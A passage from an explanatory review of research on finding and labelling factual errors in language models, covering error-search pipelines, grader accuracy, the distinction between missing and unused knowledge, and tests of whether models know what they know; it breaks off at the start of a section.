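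Song and colleagues tested the value of these steps on four models. With random paragraphs, the overall error rate barely rose over 20 rounds. With retrieval but no pruning, it rose, but after a few rounds it was lower than with the full method. Writing the questions cost about $30 per model, and running the models cost from $0.35 for GPT-4o-mini to $48 for DeepSeek-R1, which writes long chains of reasoning even for multiple-choice questions.

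### How much better the search is

When SEA and AutoBencher each used 2,000 questions, the models got an average of 38% of SEA's questions wrong, compared with 30% of AutoBencher's. The gap was largest for DeepSeek-V3, at 42% against 26%. Song and colleagues put SEA's cost per error at a ninth of AutoBencher's.

Some of this gap may come from how obscure the questions are. AutoBencher was designed to keep only topics whose Wikipedia articles have at least 500,000 views, whereas SEA has no such limit. One SEA question was about which art space showed Clare Kenny's "If I was a Rich Girl" in 2019. GPT-4o named a London gallery instead of Kunst Raum Riehen. This is a real knowledge error, but few users will ever encounter it.

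Song and colleagues also report finding 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery, at 1/599 of the cost per error. This comparison is much weaker, because that method was designed to explore what a model can do and has no knowledge source. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) describe it in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*. One model, called the scientist, invents a type of task, writes the code to test it, and keeps it only if it is interestingly different from earlier ones. When GPT-4o was both scientist and test subject, 5,000 attempts produced 1,330 tasks at about $0.10 each. The tasks included puzzles, legal texts and creative writing, and human reviewers judged 92.2% of them valid. Lu and colleagues highlight, among other failures, a failure to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row.

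The 40.7 figure compares failed tasks of this sort with SEA's source errors, which are paragraphs. A method that must invent a new kind of task each time will produce fewer failures than one that can move from one exhibition list to the next, so the comparison with AutoBencher is more informative.

Five college students checked 1,000 randomly chosen questions against the paragraphs they were generated from. Every reference answer was in its paragraph and correct according to it. This is good evidence that GPT-4o copied the answers faithfully, but it doesn't test whether Wikipedia is correct.

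Another of Song and colleagues' results raises doubts about the quality of the questions. They asked GPT-4o 1,000 questions it had previously missed, this time including the source text. It got only 28.6% right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Song and colleagues conclude that the model relied on its memory over the text. But GPT-4o had written these questions and answers from the same paragraphs, so it is strange that it did so poorly with the text included. Ambiguous questions could be part of the explanation. They would be rare in the students' random sample but much more common among questions a model is marked wrong on, so anyone reusing such a dataset should reread some of the failed questions.

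### Which models fail together

Song and colleagues also gave each model the questions that SEA had found for the others. The results of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated at 0.917 on the questions found for GPT-4o, but at 0.423 on those found for GPT-4o-mini. Song and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained the smaller model to imitate the larger one. Another possible explanation is that the smaller model lacks most of the knowledge that the larger one lacks, and much more. An error dataset built for a large model may therefore work for a smaller model from the same family, but one built for the smaller model is less likely to work for the larger.

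Models from different companies, such as Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, had more moderate correlations of 0.4 to 0.5. Even across companies, though, the errors of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini overlapped heavily in culture and the arts, while Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output shared errors in health and the natural sciences.

### Searching by single facts

A knowledge graph stores facts separately, as triplets of subject, relation and object, such as (Napoleon, native language, Corsican), while a paragraph doesn't mark where one fact ends and the next begins. Wang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying the Achilles' Heel*, used triplets from Wikidata, a free knowledge graph with over 100 million items, in a search method called HalluHunter. The method comes from a 2024 preprint of the same title, which they later extended to newer models. They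 tested nine models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025.

Fixed rules turn each triplet into a yes/no question, a multiple-choice question or an open question. The wrong options come from other triplets with the same relation, so for the question about Napoleon they are other people's native languages. Open questions use only facts with a single recorded answer, which allows a question about China's capital but rules out one about "the city of China".

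These are single-hop questions, which need one fact. A multi-hop question, such as where Michelle Obama's spouse studied, needs several facts in sequence. Questions get harder as hops are added. GPT-4o correctly answered 72.6% of single-hop multiple-choice questions in science and technology, 49.6% of two-hop questions and 33.4% of four-hop questions. But a wrong answer to a multi-hop question doesn't show which step the model got wrong, which is another reason to ask for one fact at a time.

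The first round uses random triplets, with 1,000 questions of each type in each of three fields. Every later round generates 1,000 new ones based on the previous round. For each earlier question, there is a 20% chance that the next one will use a relation on which the model has done badly. Otherwise, the program picks a random fact if the model answered correctly, or a fact about one of the ten most similar subjects if it answered incorrectly. For example, a mistake about hydrogen's atomic mass might lead to a question about oxygen.

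GPT-4o's accuracy in the humanities fell steeply as the search went on:

| Question type | Random round | One search round | Five search rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 84.4% | 71.0% | 65.8% |
| Multiple choice | 82.9% | 68.3% | 54.1% |
| Open | 50.8% | 20.4% | 9.1% |

Wang and colleagues summarise their results as errors on up to 55% of questions, but the error rate on the open questions was much higher. GPT-4o was marked wrong on 90.9% of them in the last round.

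Not all of these are knowledge errors. The prompts don't allow a model to abstain, and the program counts any abstention as wrong. An automatic grader also scores open answers by their similarity to the reference answer. On 500 human-labelled answers, it caught 97.9% of the wrong ones, but only 78.2% of those it marked wrong were wrong, which means it marked about a quarter of the right answers wrong. If the same rates apply to GPT-4o's random round, its true accuracy on open humanities questions was about 67%, not the recorded 51%, and a third of its recorded errors were right answers. Wang and colleagues chose this grader to miss as few errors as possible, and they leave the suspected errors for people to check. Skipping that check would be a mistake for anyone training a detector, because some right answers would be labelled as errors.

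### Pipelines without a search

Random questions can still produce plenty of errors if the questions are hard or the models weak. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) describes PsiloQA, a dataset built without using earlier failures to guide the questions. GPT-4o read random Wikipedia passages in 14 languages and wrote three questions of varying difficulty for each, with answers. Twenty-four models answered the questions without the passages. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the passage and marked the exact words that were wrong. Filters removed refusals, opinion questions, and questions that make no sense without the passage.

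The result has about 70,000 examples, and roughly four in five contain an error. With errors this common, a search would save very little. The labelling cost $535, while Rykov and colleagues estimate about $3,000 for a smaller, human-labelled dataset. However, the examples are spread over many models, averaging about 2,900 each, and only a third of the examples are in English.

Later models may learn the answers to published questions, as with the title of Kalai's dissertation. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) therefore generate new questions from Wikipedia each time they test a model with *HalluLens*. This makes results harder to reproduce, so they also require different versions of the test to give similar scores. One task has short factual questions, another asks for longer texts, and a third asks about things that don't exist, which a good model should decline to describe.

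Bang and colleagues also define hallucination differently from most of the other groups. In their example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 gives Tokyo 2021 as the latest Summer Olympics. The answer is out of date, but it agrees with the training data, so they do not call it a hallucination. A search that relies on current Wikipedia pages would count it as an error. That is correct if the detector is meant to protect users from false answers, although the error has more to do with the model's training cutoff than with a failure to learn.

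### What a search cannot estimate

GPT-4o got 49% of open humanities questions wrong in HalluHunter's random round and 91% after five rounds of searching. Only the selection of questions had changed, not the model's knowledge, so the 91% doesn't measure how often GPT-4o errs in general. A detector's precision measured on such questions would be too high for the same reason.

A random sample is much better than a search for estimating an error rate, and it doesn't have to be large. If a model misses 5% of 1,000 random questions, the margin of error is about plus or minus 1.4 percentage points. It makes sense to use a random set to measure how common errors are and a search to collect more of them, and to keep the two sets of results separate. HalluHunter's first round already provides a random set. SEA's first batch is a poorer substitute because its 1,000 questions come from only 40 paragraphs.

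Searching near earlier failures also tends to produce many errors of the same kind, and the starting point affects which kind. When Song and colleagues started with random paragraphs instead of a balanced selection from 13 categories, the main topics included baseball, American football, railway projects and Russian localities. A detector trained on the resulting questions might learn a lot about sports records but very little about medicine.

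HalluHunter's random choices reduce this problem. *Identifying the Achilles' Heel* measures how much of the rest of the knowledge graph lies one link away from the subjects visited. The search averaged 47% on this measure after 5,000 questions, compared with 41% for random selection, but it did worse than random selection on multiple-choice and open questions in social science. Broad coverage of subjects does not make the errors a representative sample.

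### Whether the failures form patterns

If the errors cluster, a short description might be enough to warn people about them. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, set out two measures for deciding whether a pattern is worth describing. For a group of questions *G*,

coverage = wrong answers in *G* / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in *G* / right answers in *G*

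A pattern has to cover enough errors and be reliable enough. A pattern such as "difficult questions" may cover most errors but also many right answers, while a very narrow pattern may be reliable but cover almost no errors. Stringham and colleagues set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, or at least one wrong answer in three.

They applied this to existing labels in two test collections. In a set of 4,900 school maths problems labelled by skill, five skills passed for GPT-3.5-turbo and together covered 37.6% of its errors. For GPT-4o, only one passed, covering 11.2%. On the health questions of MMLU, a large exam-style test, two subjects passed for GPT-3.5-turbo and covered 36.7%. So patterns exist, but they covered much less of the stronger model's errors. These models are older and were tested on maths and exam questions, so the result may not carry over to single facts.

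The descriptions from SEA do badly by this standard. Song and colleagues had a language model summarise the errors, which produced phrases such as trouble with chronology and unfamiliarity with locations. Readers can't tell from these phrases how often the same models get dates and places right. A small classifier, trained to predict from a paragraph's text whether GPT-4o would fail on it, was right only about 68% of the time, which suggests the failures follow no simple pattern in the text.

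HalluHunter has an advantage here because every fact comes with a named relation. On "mass excess", a quantity in nuclear physics, GPT-4o got only 69 of 291 questions right, or about 3.2 wrong answers for each right one. Claude 3.5 Haiku got 31% right on prime factors, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got about 60%. These patterns are specific enough to act on, though each covers only a small part of a model's errors.

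Finding a pattern automatically is harder than confirming one. Stringham and colleagues tested four methods on patterns they already knew, scoring each description from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Showing GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common worked best overall, with scores mostly between 3 and 4.5. A method that first grouped similar questions by their embeddings never scored above 3.25.

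They then taught 20 people descriptions of GPT-3.5-turbo's strengths and weaknesses on MMLU. Eighteen of them became better at predicting when the model would fail. On questions about general facts, their accuracy rose from 13% to 87%. But on moral scenarios it fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied the descriptions to questions that didn't match them.

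## Labelling answers as right, wrong, or known but missed

Graders mislabel some answers in an error dataset, and their mistakes affect any detector trained on the labels and any test that uses them. Even when a grader correctly marks an answer wrong, the label doesn't show whether the model lacks the fact or has it but failed to produce it under that prompt.

### Matching words

The simplest grader is exact match, in which a program counts a reply as right if it contains the reference answer letter for letter. This works when replies are short. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, read 40 replies that exact match had marked wrong and found only one that was essentially right. They had made matching easy by choosing questions with short reference answers, showing the model examples of brief replies, and cutting each reply off after five tokens (words or pieces of words). Because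 they checked only 40 replies, the true share of right replies among those marked wrong could plausibly be as high as 13%.

Exact match does much worse on less tidy material. In *HalluCounter*, Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues (2025) built a large dataset from *Jeopardy!* quiz show questions and collections of science, maths and general knowledge questions. Before labelling it, they ran a pilot in which three expert annotators judged 500 replies. String matching gave the same label as the annotators for 69.4% of the replies, while three language models acting as graders agreed with the annotators on 89.4% to 89.8%. Because the models' results were so close, the team chose the smallest, Qwen2.5-32B, which anyone can download.

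Many detector studies use a softer kind of matching called ROUGE-L, which Chin-Yew Lin developed in 2004 for judging summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that the reply and the reference answer share in the same order, with gaps allowed:

score = 2 × shared words / (words in reply + words in reference)

By convention, a reply that scores below 0.3 counts as wrong. If the reference is "Paris" and the model replies "The capital of France is Paris", the score is 2 × 1 / (6 + 1), or 0.29, so a correct answer counts as wrong. ChatGPT gave the date of Nicky Hayden's death as 19 May 2017 instead of 22 May 2017. Two of the three words match, so the incorrect date scores 0.67 and is not counted as wrong.

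*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared two graders, ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini, with human judgement on 200 answers that Mistral-7B, a small open model, had given to questions people once typed into Google. Each grader caught 95.7% of the answers that the three annotators judged wrong. But the annotators agreed with only 40.1% of ROUGE's "wrong" labels, compared with 73.6% of GPT-4o-mini's. One passage in the paper describes ROUGE's weakness as missed hallucinations, but the results table and the abstract both show false alarms. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two graders disagreed, so both would probably do better on an ordinary sample.

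The same study tested four other automatic scores, including BERTScore, which compares meanings with embeddings instead of matching words. All four were worse than ROUGE at separating right answers from wrong ones, with GPT-4o-mini's labels as the standard.

### How bad labels flatter a detector

*The Illusion of Progress* also scored several detectors twice, once against ROUGE labels and once against GPT-4o-mini's. Perplexity, a detector that flags an answer if the model gave its words a low probability, had the largest drop. Its AUROC on Mistral's answers to the Google questions fell from 0.852 with ROUGE labels to 0.584 with GPT-4o-mini's.

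The paper reports this as a drop of 45.9%, calculated by dividing the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the original score gives 31%. Neither percentage is very informative, because an AUROC of 0.50 is chance level. The detector's margin above chance fell from 0.352 to 0.084, so it lost about three quarters of its apparent skill.

That was the worst case. The averages over three sets of questions look like this:

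| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE labels | Llama-3.1-8B, model grader | Mistral-7B, ROUGE labels | Mistral-7B, model grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it is asked the same question repeatedly, and EigenScore measures how much its activations vary. With ROUGE labels, EigenScore looks like the best of the three detectors on both models. With the model grader's labels, semantic entropy is well ahead of EigenScore, so anyone relying on the ROUGE results would have chosen the wrong detector.

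Length explains much of this. Replies of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below ROUGE's threshold, whether or not they were right. EigenScore rises with length, with a correlation of 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. If a detector and the labels both depend on length, they will agree even if neither reflects whether the replies are right. In one test, the researchers padded Mistral's replies by repeating their sentences, which added no information but raised the AUROC on the Google questions from 0.852 to 0.964.

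Length still carries some signal, since wrong answers also tended to be longer under GPT-4o-mini's labels. The lower scores are inexact too, because GPT-4o-mini certainly makes some random labelling mistakes, which pull any detector's AUROC towards 0.50. Mistakes that follow the same pattern as the detector are much more dangerous, because they raise its score and make it look successful.

### Using a model as the grader

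Unlike a string match, a model grader can accept "11" where the reference is "Eleven".

Recent graders are consistent with one another. For *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, researchers at Google and the Technion had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 grade the same 4,160 replies, and the two agreed on 98.2%. The possible labels were "correct", "incorrect", "partly correct" (right, but at a different level of detail), and "other". Nearly all the disagreements involved "partly correct" or "other". One grader chose "correct" and the other "incorrect" for only about one reply in 900.

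The graders disagreed about rounded numbers and short names. GPT-5 rejected "approximately 160 million" as the number of iPhone 11s sold because the reference answer was 159.2 million. Gemini gave only partial credit for "Akshardham", the usual short name of a Delhi temple complex that the reference answer called "Swaminarayan Akshardham". Graders need a rule to settle such cases, so their prompt should include one.

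The 90% in *HalluCounter* measures agreement with people, so it is not comparable with the 98.2%. Two graders can agree by making the same mistake, and they always share the reference answer, so if that answer is wrong, both will mark a correct reply wrong.

Refusals need their own label. In *The Illusion of Progress*, GPT-4o-mini could mark a reply as a refusal, but the study then counted refusals as hallucinations. That would be a bad choice for an error dataset, because a detector trained on such labels would learn to flag "I don't know", which is often the best answer the model could have given.

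### Checkers for particular kinds of claim

Sometimes there is no reference answer, but there is a place to look the claim up. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, wrote 10,923 prompts for nine tasks and built a separate checker for each. Every checker breaks a reply into small units and then tests each unit. Some of them are:

| Task | Unit | How the checker tests it |
|---|---|---|
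| Writing Python code | Each package the code imports | Looks it up in the Python Package Index |
| Finding scientific references | Each title | Looks it up in Semantic Scholar, a database of papers |
| Writing a biography | Each claim | Uses FActScore, an earlier fact-checking tool |
| Summarising a text | Each claim | Has GPT-3.5 compare it with the text |
| Describing a meeting that could not have happened | The whole reply | Has Llama-2-70B judge whether the model went along with it |

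A model's hallucination score is the average share of failed units, excluding replies in which it declined to answer. Ravichander and colleagues checked about 150,000 replies by 14 models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4's score ranged from 4% to 86% depending on the task.

They also labelled 100 units by hand for each of three tasks whose checkers rely on a language model. The checkers matched these labels on 91% of units for summaries, 92% for simplified texts and 83% for the impossible meetings.

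Looking a package up in an index is more reliable than that, but it only shows whether the package exists, not whether it is any use for the job. Similarly, a paper can exist without supporting the claim a model attaches to it, a problem that Ravichander and colleagues explicitly leave for later work. Another weakness is that the right answer in their yes/no tasks is always "yes" for questions about prime numbers and always "no" for questions about senators and flight connections, so a model that tends to say "no" will do well on senators without knowing anything about them.

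For single facts, a checker like this is most useful where a complete official list exists. Searching an encyclopedia or the web is a much looser test, and it left many claims in GPT-5-mini's articles undecided.

### How a few grading mistakes multiply

A grader that is nearly always right can still add many false errors to an error dataset. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. The grader catches all 100 wrong answers but also marks 3% of the right ones, or 27, as wrong. The dataset contains 127 answers labelled as errors, and 27 of them (21%) are actually right answers.

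In general,

spurious share = *f*(1 − *e*) / [*f*(1 − *e*) + *ce*]

where *e* is the model's true error rate, *f* the share of right answers that the grader fails, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it catches. With *f* at 3% and *c* at 100%, the spurious share is 3% for a model that gets half the questions wrong, 21% for one that gets a tenth wrong, and 60% for one that gets a fiftieth wrong. As with wrong reference answers, the same rate of mistakes does more damage the better the model is. If the grader made mistakes at the rate of about 10% seen in *HalluCounter*, in both directions, half of the errors recorded for a model with a 10% error rate would be spurious.

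The spurious errors are all among the 127 failures, so a person or a stronger grader can reread just those instead of all 1,000 answers. Wrong answers that the grader passes are harder to find, but they have little effect on the "right" group when most answers are right.

When checking for faulty questions, it also makes sense to start with those that every model fails. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* describes a review of 237 facts, chosen because four leading models had all failed at least one of the questions about each. The questions were faulty for 43 of these facts (18%). In a sample of 50 facts where three of the four models had failed, only three (6%) had faulty questions.

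### Separating missing from unused knowledge

A wrong answer is a missing-knowledge error if the model does not answer the question correctly under any prompt tried, and an unused-knowledge error if the same model answers it correctly under other prompts. The distinction matters because a model that lacks a fact has to look it up or abstain, while a model that has the fact may only need a different prompt.

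Simhi and colleagues built their procedure, WACK, around this distinction. The name stands for "wrong answers despite having correct knowledge". They took 30,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and kept those with short answers. Then they did the following for each of three open models:

1. Show the model three example questions with correct answers, followed by the test question.
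2. Collect six answers. One is greedy, meaning that the model always picks the most probable next token, and five are random samples at a temperature of 0.5.
3. Compare each answer with the reference by exact match.
4. If all six are wrong, record a missing-knowledge error. If all six are right, count the fact as known. Leave out everything in between.
5. Ask the known questions again with an altered prompt. A wrong answer now is an unused-knowledge error.

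*HACK*, a later paper from the same group, gives the size of each group after step 4:

| Model and questions | All six right | In between | All six wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 66.0% | 3.4% | 30.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, TriviaQA | 67.1% | 3.8% | 29.1% |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 64.6% | 3.6% | 31.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 30.8% | 4.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Natural Questions | 34.5% | 5.3% | 60.1% |
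| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 31.1% | 4.7% | 64.2% |

Very few questions fall in between, partly because the temperature is low. At 0.5 a model tends to repeat its most likely answer, so its six answers are often nearly the same. This makes the two ends look more like natural categories than they may be.

In step 5, Simhi and colleagues tried four alterations, from mild to severe. The first simply asks for factual and precise answers. The second is a request in the voice of some character, such as a flustered grandmother or a bartender. The third describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a test so hard that half marks are enough to pass; it contains typos and casts Bob, the weaker student, as the one answering. The last replaces the three correct examples with false ones, such as Berlin as the capital of France. The models then missed this share of the answers they had known:

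| Altered prompt | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Request for accuracy | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Character voice | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Alice and Bob | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| False examples | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

The overall range is 4% to 24%. For example, Llama named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal all six times, then switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful answers.

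The first three alterations also cut the number of worked examples from three to one, which alone could account for some of the errors, so the results don't show that asking for accuracy makes models less accurate. A model that sees three false examples may answer wrongly because it is continuing the pattern, which is a reasonable reading of the prompt and not much of a memory failure. Mistral may have been doing this when it answered that the stars on the American flag are red. For *HACK*, the group dropped the false examples and added ordinary instructions of the kind people give an assistant. The models still missed between 3.7% and 10.6% of known answers, which is the result most relevant to everyday use.

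### Testing whether the distinction is real

If unused-knowledge and missing-knowledge errors are really different, a remedy that adds no information should help only with the first kind. Simhi and colleagues tested this on 500 errors of each kind by starting the prompt with a sentence that asked for accurate answers despite any problems in the text. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the unused-knowledge errors, depending on the model and the altered prompt, but only about 1% to 3% of the missing-knowledge errors.

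Part of this large gap follows from the definitions. An unused-knowledge error is one that another prompt is already known to fix, so changing the prompt again was bound to help more with these errors. The sentence even fixed 17% to 34% of the errors that had appeared under the first alteration, which was itself a request for accuracy, so any rewording might have worked about as well.

*HACK* contains a better test because it leaves the prompt alone and changes the model's activations instead, a technique called steering. The researchers averaged the activations for right answers and for wrong ones, and added a multiple of the difference while the model was answering:

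new activation = old activation + α × (average for right answers − average for wrong answers)

They steered the model at 48 of its attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Steering adds no facts, so it should correct an error only when the model already has the fact it needs. On TriviaQA it corrected 13% to 21% of unused-knowledge errors and 5% to 7% of missing-knowledge errors. This difference is fairly good evidence that there are two kinds of error. The corrections in the second group also suggest that the model had some of the facts labelled missing, though a few could be lucky guesses.

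### Which errors models share

The same procedure shows how specific an error dataset is to its model. Simhi and colleagues compare two lists of questions using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them. Identical lists score 1 and lists with no questions in common score 0.

For the questions that two models know, the score was around 0.8 on TriviaQA and 0.6 on Natural Questions. For unused-knowledge errors on questions that both models know, it was only 0.1 to 0.36, and in *HACK*, with the milder prompts, it was 0.09 to 0.16. These scores are still above chance, since two models that each missed a random 5% of the same questions would score about 0.03. Some facts therefore seem easier to miss than others.

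Models share many of their missing-knowledge errors. On TriviaQA, each model knows about 66% of the answers. With a similarity of 0.8, both models in a pair know about 59% and at least one knows about 73%. Neither reliably knows the remaining 27%, and at least one doesn't reliably know 41%, so the similarity for facts they don't reliably know is about 0.65. The same calculation gives about 0.8 on Natural Questions.

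Different models make different errors mainly when they miss facts they know. Similar models lack largely the same facts. A list of facts that Llama-3.1-8B lacks would therefore be a good starting point for Mistral-7B, but a list of facts that Llama-3.1-8B knows but misses would be nearly useless. Even for a single model, the second list depends heavily on the prompt. Lists from two different prompts had a similarity of only 0.29 to 0.47.

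Known but missed answers are a minority of these small models' errors. Llama missed about 840 known TriviaQA answers when prompted to be accurate, compared with 7,356 questions on which all six of its answers were wrong.

### Facts that models store but do not produce

In larger models the balance is reversed. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* introduced a benchmark called WikiProfile, with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The ten questions do three jobs:

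- Two test whether the model has stored the fact. They give it the Wikipedia text up to the point where the name comes, and the model has to supply "Bobby Paterson".
- Four test whether the model can produce the fact without that text. Two ask for the bassist and two ask for the band, in different wording.
- Four repeat these as multiple-choice questions.

Each model answered every question eight times. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are right. The fact counts as stored if the model passes *either* of the first two questions, and as known if it passes *all* of the next four. The researchers ran those four questions both with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers.

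| Model | Not stored | Stored, not known | Known only with thinking | Known directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 19.6% | 10.3% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% |

(The rows fall slightly short of 100% because a few facts were not stored but the model worked them out by thinking.)

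*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports that GPT-5, without thinking, failed on about 38% of the facts, though it had stored nearly nine out of ten of those. In models built for thinking, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not produce directly, and 5% to 15% of the facts they had not stored.

The definitions exaggerate the gap because passing at least one of two questions is much easier than passing four of four. A model with a 90% chance of passing any question, independently of the others, would appear to store 99% of facts but know only 66%, even with no difference between storing and producing. Real results are not independent, and the wording of a question made no significant difference in 104 statistical tests, so the true effect of the definitions is smaller.

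Scoring each direction separately gives a cleaner measure. For the facts it had stored, GPT-5 named the later item in the text, such as the bassist, 83% of the time, and the earlier item, such as the band, 74% of the time. In multiple choice, the earlier item was easier, at 91% against 86%. GPT-5 could recognise many answers it couldn't produce, which supports the view that it had stored them.

Page popularity had a similar effect. GPT-5 had stored 98% of the facts from the most-read fifth of pages and 91% of those from the least-read fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly produce 78% of those from the most-read pages but only 53% of those from the least-read. But all the facts come from the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles, and models have probably stored far less of what appears deep in an article or only on an obscure website.

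### Learned mistakes and competing associations

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) divides errors into four kinds. In a knowledge deficit, the model lacks the relevant knowledge. In wrong knowledge, it has learned a false fact. In context distraction, something in the prompt keeps the model from using a fact it has learned, and in unstable inference, its answers vary from one attempt to the next. Errors of the first two kinds would mostly fall into WACK's all-wrong group.

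Distraction covers errors such as answering "Einstein" when the description rules him out. To test whether frequent associations cause such errors, Tong and colleagues trained three small models further on text about 50 pairs of invented people. The people in each pair shared several facts, but the text mentioned one of those facts more often for one person than for the other. The larger the imbalance, the more the fact biased the model towards the person it was mentioned with more often, even though it was equally true of both. The effect was strong in Ministral-3 and weak in Llama-3.2. These results support the idea that a frequent association can override a correct one, at least for questions with two candidates.

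Ravichander and colleagues look for the cause of errors in the training data instead. An error is type A if the data contained the correct fact, type B if it contained a false version or the model took a fact out of context, and type C if it contained neither. The data often contained the correct information when models made up US senators' education, and often contained the false names when models made up software packages. Like Meta's method for Llama 3, this requires access to the training text. A type A error also doesn't necessarily mean the model knew the answer but missed it, because a model can be trained on a fact without retaining it.

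### Whether six answers can show that a fact is missing

A model can answer a question wrong six times even if it sometimes gets it right. If attempts are independent, a model with a 10% chance of answering correctly each time has a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of missing all six. With a 20% chance of answering correctly, it misses all six about a quarter of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, six wrong answers rule out only success rates above about 39%. Ruling out rates above 5% takes 59 wrong answers in a row. One of WACK's six answers comes from greedy decoding rather than random sampling, so its evidence is slightly weaker than these figures suggest.

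Simhi and colleagues tested how much their settings affected the labels by relabelling 1,000 TriviaQA questions with different worked examples, temperatures, reply lengths and numbers of answers. On average, two settings gave the same label for 92% to 94% of the questions. Agreement was lowest, at about 80%, when they left out the worked examples. The prompt therefore matters more than the number of answers, and asking 59 times with the same prompt would do little to reduce its effect on the labels.

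WikiProfile uses eight answers per question because that keeps the estimated share of facts a model gets right stable to within half a percentage point. That is enough for comparing models, but it doesn't make the label on each fact reliable. If a model answers a question correctly about half the time, its score can fall on either side of the threshold by luck.

Consistently correct answers in the all-right group may still be guesses. Mistral placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean six times, then placed it in the Pacific under an altered prompt. There are only a few oceans, and at a low temperature a model repeats its first guess, so all six correct answers could come from one lucky guess. The later error would then not be a failure to use knowledge. Questions with many possible answers, such as those asking for names or exact dates, make lucky guesses much less likely.

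"Missing" should be read as "not found with these prompts". One correct answer to a hard, open question is good evidence that the model has the fact, but no number of wrong answers proves that it doesn't. For a strong model, six short answers without thinking would mislabel many stored facts as missing. A more careful procedure would ask the all-wrong questions again, with thinking switched on and with the text that normally precedes the fact, before labelling the knowledge as missing. It would also keep all six answers rather than just the count, since the same wrong title six times suggests a false fact or a fixed guess, while six different wrong titles suggest that the model has no relevant information.

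## Flagging errors by questioning the model again

The simplest detectors need no training. They ask the model more questions and flag an answer if the replies give a reason to doubt it. Anyone who can send a prompt can use most of these checks, and they still run after a company replaces the model. Users do need an error dataset to measure how many of a particular model's errors a check catches and how many right answers it flags by mistake.

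### Asking the model whether it knows

We can ask a model whether it knows how to answer a question, without showing it any answer, and treat a "no" as a flag. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, tested this on 18 models released between March 2024 and August 2025, using 453 very hard questions from science, maths and social science. Each model answered the question in one conversation. In a separate conversation, where it couldn't see its answer, it was asked whether it knew how to solve the problem. It scored a point for saying "yes" when its answer had been right or "no" when its answer had been wrong.

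Answering yes or no at random would score 50% on average, however many questions the model got right. On a 15-question subset, the 18 models scored between 29% (Claude 3 Haiku) and 63% (o4-mini), with GPT-5 Thinking at 61%. Twelve scored below 50%. Overconfidence would explain this, because the score of a model that always answers "yes" equals its accuracy, which is low on questions this hard. A model that always answered "no" would score well even if it couldn't tell which questions it gets right. Fifteen questions are too few to rank the models, and many of the questions require long reasoning as well as facts.

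Self-reports have another weakness. As *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?* argues, a model's stated confidence may come from learning which ratings are likely or welcome in a given context, and not from any signal about its own knowledge. The researchers therefore designed a test that relies on what a model does, called the Delegate Game:

1. The model answers a full set of questions, which gives a baseline.
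2. It then sees a record of earlier questions that shows how often a teammate was right.
3. For each new question, it either answers or hands the question to the teammate. The goal is to get as many right answers as possible for the team.

A model that can predict which questions it will get wrong should beat its baseline by handing those questions over. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a follow-up posted on the forum LessWrong, 8 of 11 models beat their baselines on multiple-choice science questions. Only two did on SimpleQA, whose short factual questions are much closer to the ones in an error dataset. Several models did better on SimpleQA when the researchers converted it to multiple choice.

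Some models failed because they handed over too many or too few questions, even though their choices were partly sensible. To measure how well the models chose, separately from how many questions they handed over, the researchers calculated the correlation between handing a question over and having missed it at baseline, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The highest correlation for any model was 0.32. If a model missed half the questions and handed over half, this would mean it had missed 66% of those it handed over, compared with 50% if it had picked them at random. Even 0.32 may overstate how well the models can identify their own errors, because they can use clues such as the length of a question.

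The check is too weak to use alone, but it requires only one short decision per question, so it could still help in choosing which answers to examine more closely. All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and the newer and larger ones generally did better.

### Asking whether the answer is true

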